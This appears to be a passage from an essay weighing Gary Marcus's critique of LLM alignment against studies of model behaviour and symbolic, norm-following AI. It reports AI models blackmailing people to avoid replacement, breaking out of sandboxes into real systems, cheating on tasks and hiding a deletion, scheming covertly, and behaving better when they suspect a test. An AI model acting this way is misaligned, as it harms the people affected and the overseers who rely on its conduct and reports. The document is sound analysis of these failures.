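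Marcus treats these as one failure, because in both cases the system has nothing to check its output against. One of his examples of hallucination was ChatGPT's statement that the American actor Harry Shearer is British, although Wikipedia correctly gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. This error counts as misalignment in the broad sense that nobody intended it, but that sense also covers every software bug.

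LawAI's commentary on the Anthropic study draws on criminal law's distinction between an innocent mistake and an act with a guilty mind. It applies the distinction without assuming that LLMs have real intentions, treating the threat of replacement only as the best explanation of why the models chose blackmail.

The two kinds of failure differ partly in whether better information would have prevented them. ChatGPT would probably have got Shearer's nationality right if it had been given the right page. The models that blackmailed Kyle already had all the relevant facts and used them, so a reliable database, which Marcus recommends as a remedy for hallucination, would not have stopped them.

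Some cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. They were acting partly on a false picture of the world that people had given them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but most of the transcripts came from its own testing and training, so the search is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

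### Whether control got better

Results from Anthropic's sandbox test can be compared directly over time. The test uses a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Pogorelec gives a figure of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Control improved a great deal on this measure, and the drop in blackmail after Anthropic changed its training also suggests improvement.

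The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often agents built on different developers' models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

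| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Marcus wrote in 2025 that nobody in the industry had any idea how to stop models from misbehaving. A gap this wide between LLMs of the same period suggests that some developers have since learned a good deal about how to do so.

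A rate of 0.8% is still high for an agent that works all day. If each run had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. In 10,000 runs there would be about 80 cases. The average can also hide a much higher rate in one scenario. An agent that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a user whose work resembled that scenario would find it very unreliable.

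Low rates in tests may also make the models look safer than they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and may behave well for other reasons. But in the 2025 blackmail study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Nobody yet knows how much of the later improvement would persist outside tests.

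Other results from 2026 are closer to Marcus's view. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI gave five leading models security tests with explicit limits, and all five cheated. When asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the program that looked for cheating may have missed some. In another AISI test, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had permitted in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these actions affected real people and organisations.

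In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, took a much more favourable view, calling most current LLMs "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He knew of the blackmail results but considered them the easy version of the problem, because the models stated their bad reasoning openly and researchers could build scenarios that brought it out. He argued that developers can find such faults and train them away. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes Hubinger's assessment on the basis of everyday use, and singles out two Claude models that seemed much worse in practice than Anthropic's descriptions had suggested.

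Hubinger worried about later systems, because people will find it hard to check the work of a model smarter than they are. Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, may also reward a model for gathering power and hiding its aims. Marcus expects alignment to fail because LLMs understand too little of the world, while Hubinger most fears failures from models that understand it very well.

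## In 2026: the call for AI that can represent and reason about norms

In June 2025 Marcus saw "zero chance" of slowing the AI race, but Marcus (2026) called for a pause in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, a post of 9 September. He proposed that companies stop building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", his term for AI that people cannot trust or align to human values. Alignment researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Marcus's term is broader, since an AI that obeyed every shutdown command but gave dangerous advice would also be incorrigible in his sense.

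The pause would last until there were better technical and political answers, and until then companies would stop giving such systems access to the internet. Marcus ruled out a permanent ban, even on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had lost faith in the US government, so he leaned towards a public boycott as a last resort. He expected critics to object that China would not pause, and answered that it was time to make a deal with China.

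On the technical side, Marcus wanted AI that follows instructions reliably and consistently. If developers cannot make LLMs do that, he wrote, they should start over and "make determinism the central mission".

### Catastrophe without extinction

Marcus does not expect AI to wipe out humanity. He argues that people are too widely spread, genetically diverse and resilient for that, and that they would fight back against machines that tried to take over. He called his p(doom), slang for the probability of such an outcome, low and his "p(dystopia)" high, but gave no number for either. The catastrophes he had in mind include AI-generated pathogens, wars that start or escalate through disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

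Others who want a slowdown are more pessimistic than Marcus. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told New York City Council in October that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, which could end in extinction (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Marcus's resilience argument does not fully address Coxon's concern, because Marcus assumes an opponent that people could survive fighting.

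Marcus quoted a post in which Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warnings as evidence that the companies have no plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But Marcus is arguing about present systems, which he considers too unreliable rather than too smart, and Hubinger had called most LLMs of 2025 "pretty well aligned". Hubinger's remark about superintelligence therefore does not support Marcus's claim that the industry admits it has no way to make today's LLMs reliable.

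In October, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) listed harms that Marcus thought AI was already causing, including deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks. In many of these cases, a person wants to do harm and the AI helps. An AI that followed instructions more reliably would help such people more, so addressing these cases calls for a system that can refuse.

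### Agents with internet access

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest unreleased models could not be released safely. The same day, Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, asked AI companies to withdraw agents with internet access until they had adequate safety solutions. He also wanted them never to release a model without internal agreement that it was safe. If they refused, he thought the federal government should step in. He argued that internet access had made the models "fundamentally more dangerous", and that the models lack the common sense to refrain from harm.

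In a PBS segment on 31 August, Brangham and Norris reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Marcus told them that developers can't just tell an agent not to harm people or steal credentials and expect it to understand. He also read out a line in which one of the systems, during the attack, called its own actions "arguably unauthorized".

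That line fits Marcus's explanation poorly. The system had linked its action to the limit on what it was allowed to do, and continued anyway. As in the blackmail study, the rule did not take priority over the goal. His practical complaint is stronger. He argued that a monitoring program should have detected such a line, and that OpenAI's monitoring and sandboxing fell short of ordinary cybersecurity standards.

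### The programme behind the demand

The two posts explain little about what should replace LLMs, but Marcus (2020) had proposed four steps in *The Next Decade in AI*: build neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules; give them a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, some of it built in; develop tools for reasoning over that knowledge; and have the systems build and update models of particular situations.

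Marcus, Davis and a colleague had written general axioms about objects, liquids and containers. A robot with such axioms could perhaps work out how an unfamiliar kettle with a hidden spout pours, without a specific rule about kettles. The robot would need this kind of reasoning to follow a norm against harm, because it has to predict where boiling water will go before it can avoid scalding someone.

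But the four steps are aimed at reliability. In a footnote, Marcus wrote that reliability does not guarantee trustworthiness, and he listed values as a separate requirement.

In a paper with Doug Lenat, Marcus came closer to saying what those values should look like. Lenat founded Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense in formal logic. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and suggests combining LLMs with a system like Cyc to get them.

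Cyc has two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and rules and a reasoner that works out what follows from them. Lenat and Marcus use the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. One of the rules needed is that people love their children:

for all *x* and *y*: is-a(*x*, Person) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*)

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Other rules are that a daughter is a child, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and that happy people smile. The reasoner assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Anyone can then read the whole chain and see what each rule contributed. Most of the rules hold only by default, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof.

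The thirteenth capability, "explicitly ethical", is the one that deals directly with norms. Lenat and Marcus say a trustworthy AI should follow principles that appear inviolate, such as not lying and not causing physical or emotional harm. They add that people will never all agree on these principles, and that the principles change and conflict. For example, a doctor who snaps a dislocated shoulder back into place causes pain. They therefore want many sets of norms for different contexts, each inheriting from a more general set and revising it. Everyone the AI affects should be able to inspect its current ethics, and this requirement should be among the few that never change. The AI should also keep its promises, except in cases such as when a life is in danger.

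Their account of Cyc covers speed, contexts, exceptions and the weighing of arguments, but does not explain how Cyc would meet this ethical requirement. They cite work by Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus on moral axioms, but do not define harm, rank norms or specify a test that a system would have to pass. The posts of September and November 2026 add nothing to the design, so Marcus has described properties that a norm-following system should have but has not shown how to build one.

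### A rule against harm, worked through

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from Marcus or Lenat. A program controls the heating in a flat where an 84-year-old woman lives, and her son asks it to cut the bill as far as possible on a freezing night. The program has one norm:

an action is forbidden if its predicted effects include harm to any person

A world model predicts the effects of each option, and a planner chooses the cheapest option that the norm allows.

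| Option | Saving | Predicted effect | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the heating off | £4 | The flat cools to 9 °C and she risks hypothermia | No |
| Lower it to 18 °C | £1.50 | She puts on a jumper | Yes |
| Leave it at 21 °C | £0 | No change | Yes |

The planner lowers the heating to 18 °C. It would reject the first option even if the saving were £4,000, because its code gives the norm priority and never weighs money against it. RLHF does not give norms this priority, because a harmful reply becomes more probable if a prompt makes it look more helpful. The priority was also missing when models blackmailed Kyle.

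But the guarantee covers only how the planner uses the predictions it receives. If a calendar entry wrongly shows the woman in hospital, the program will correctly deduce that turning off the heating harms nobody. Something similar happened when testers told Claude models they were in a simulation and the models broke into real systems. A flawless reasoner given that false premise could have done the same. Somebody must also decide whether a cold, sleepless night counts as harm.

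In practice, the program would learn about the world through cameras, messages and sensors, and a neural network would probably have to judge whether a situation involves harm. If the network is right 99% of the time, the chance that it makes no error in 100 independent judgements is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, each judgement would have to be right about 99.99% of the time. Not every error would lead to injury, since some would only block a harmless action, but an attacker would search for the cases that the network gets wrong. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge a related weakness in logic itself, since a long chain of steps that are each usually true can end in a false conclusion.

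A program can check some rules without recognising harm. A reader who commented on Marcus's November post pointed out that an LLM only writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software then carries it out. Developers can put checks in that software. A correct program could restrict an agent to a list of approved internet addresses whatever the LLM wrote, but it would still allow a threatening email to an approved address.

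### What determinism would and would not fix

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. LLMs usually don't, because the software picks each word partly at random. Developers can make it always pick the most probable word. Outputs may still differ slightly because of how servers process many requests together, but engineers can fix this too. Developers can therefore achieve determinism in this strict sense without giving up LLMs.

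Determinism would make faults easier to reproduce and investigate, but it would not make the model's answers correct. After training, Marcus's 1998 copying network always gave the same answer to the same input, yet it got odd numbers wrong every time. A deterministic LLM could still handle one request well and respond badly to another that differs by a single word.

Marcus probably means something broader, a system whose behaviour follows from rules that people wrote and can check. That would help with many errors, but such a system can still pursue a bad goal consistently. For example, Bostrom's paper-clip machine could turn people into paper clips without any randomness in its behaviour.

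Marcus supports his preference by writing that no search engine, recommendation engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox on its own. But nobody gave those programs the powers of an agent. A route planner that can only display a route cannot break into anything, however it works inside. The fair comparison would be with a deterministic program that can write and run code, send messages and pursue a loosely worded goal over many hours. In November, Marcus himself proposed taking away internet access as a short-term remedy, which implies that the agent's powers are a large part of the danger.

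### Whether anyone can write the norms down

A rule against harm needs exceptions for surgery, fair competition, honest criticism and much else, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Lenat and Marcus accept this, and Cyc handles exceptions by generally following the more specific of two conflicting arguments. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc infers that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. Similarly, a rule that doctors may cause pain in treatment could override a general rule against causing pain.

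This works when somebody has foreseen the exception, but not when two norms conflict and neither is more specific, as when keeping a patient's secret would put a stranger at some risk. Lenat and Marcus write that resolving such conflicts takes "meta-reasoning", reasoning about one's own rules and arguments, but they do not say what it should conclude. Millière found that LLMs also lack a way to resolve these conflicts. Explicit norms would at least let people see the conflict and argue about it.

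Cyc's record is another reason for doubt. Lenat and Marcus report that the knowledge base took four decades and about 2,000 person-years to build, and contains tens of millions of handwritten assertions. Speed was a constant problem. Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle handle any question, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so Lenat's team switched it off and relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners instead.

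In 2020 Marcus conceded that most researchers who know of Cyc regard it as a failure. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* know and intend, but only after people had translated the story into logic by hand. Marcus still saw Cyc as proof that such reasoning is possible. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a paper that shares his aims, describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm and suggests that its closed, proprietary design may be one reason.

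LLMs might now be able to translate norms into a formal language. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's language: had someone touched a blue object in Paris on a particular day? The result looked almost right, except that the *date* was what touched the object. Today's models would do much better. Still, a similar mistake in translating a norm could change who must not harm whom, and the reasoner would then correctly apply the wrong norm.

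Symbolic AI does not have to rely on handwritten knowledge either. In 2026, Case and Danger built a program that uses no neural network and searches for short, readable rules to explain visual puzzles. They describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test, at a tiny fraction of a cent each. They do not want a return to purely symbolic AI, and they got a better result by combining their program with a neural one. However, their puzzles come with worked examples and one correct answer, which disputes about harm usually lack.

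### Written rules inside an LLM

While Marcus was calling for a different kind of system, OpenAI was training LLMs to reason about norms in plain English. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method. In RLHF, a model is never given the rules that guided the raters and has to infer them from examples. In deliberative alignment, developers start with a model that can reason in writing before it answers. They put the relevant safety rules in its prompt and collect answers whose reasoning refers to them. Then they remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the resulting examples, so that it learns to recall the rules. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the rules.

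In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The model, o1, decodes the message, reasons in writing that the user wants help breaking the law and that the code is a trick, and refuses. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer innocent requests. Marcus had predicted in 2022 that guardrails would make both kinds of error, allowing some harmful requests and refusing some innocent ones.

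OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, then applied the method to scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports how often models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to their task. The written rules forbid this and require the model to treat any contrary instruction as a violation, to assume the worst when unsure, and to refuse and report the problem if it cannot comply. The rules therefore override contrary instructions and specify a default for doubtful cases, much as the designer of a symbolic system might.

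After training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training material. This is good evidence against the view that training fixes only cases like those in the training set, and it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that examples with ethical reasons work better than examples alone.

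The improvement was smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%, and OpenAI did not fully understand why. The models had also become more likely to notice that they were in a test. When researchers edited such thoughts out of a model's reasoning, it took more covert actions, so part of the measured gain may not carry over to real use. A few serious failures also remained.

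The study weakens Marcus's claim that an LLM has nothing for a norm to attach to. People wrote the norms, the model can recall them, and its written reasoning applies them to new cases. But unlike in the heating example, where the planner enforces the norms, nothing outside the model forces it to follow them. The norms influence the probabilities the model assigns to words, and other text in the prompt may still outweigh them.

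### Limiting use instead

Marcus's colleagues at New York University, Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc, draw a different lesson from the unreliability of LLMs. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), they consider hard technical guarantees practically impossible. They want governments and companies to decide for each use how much variation in a system's answers is acceptable and to set limits accordingly.

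Dhar and Sedoc base this on DBOT, a group of LLM agents they built to value companies in the manner of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. They say Damodaran gives the same valuation each time if nothing has changed, but DBOT's valuations vary, with about two-thirds falling within roughly 7% of the average. They could reduce this spread but not eliminate it. They would trust DBOT much less if the 7% were 30%, though someone looking for house design ideas might welcome that much variety. Their model for regulation is finance, where fines in the 1990s and later laws led firms to set up compliance departments. An AI companion app, for example, might have to verify users' ages and detect when a user is at risk.

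People can use this approach before anyone has defined harm in logic or built a successor to LLMs. It suits DBOT well because people can measure the spread of its valuations and check a figure before they invest. It suits a general-purpose agent less well because a rare break-in hardly changes an average, and an agent with internet access can act outside the use it was approved for.

The two sides are closer in practice than their views on technology suggest. Marcus also pointed to finance in August, when he told Brangham and Norris that AI companies should have to follow evolving best practices and should face criminal liability if they ignore them and cause harm. His November demand to withdraw agents with internet access is a limit on use, and regulators could impose it without settling whether LLMs understand harm.
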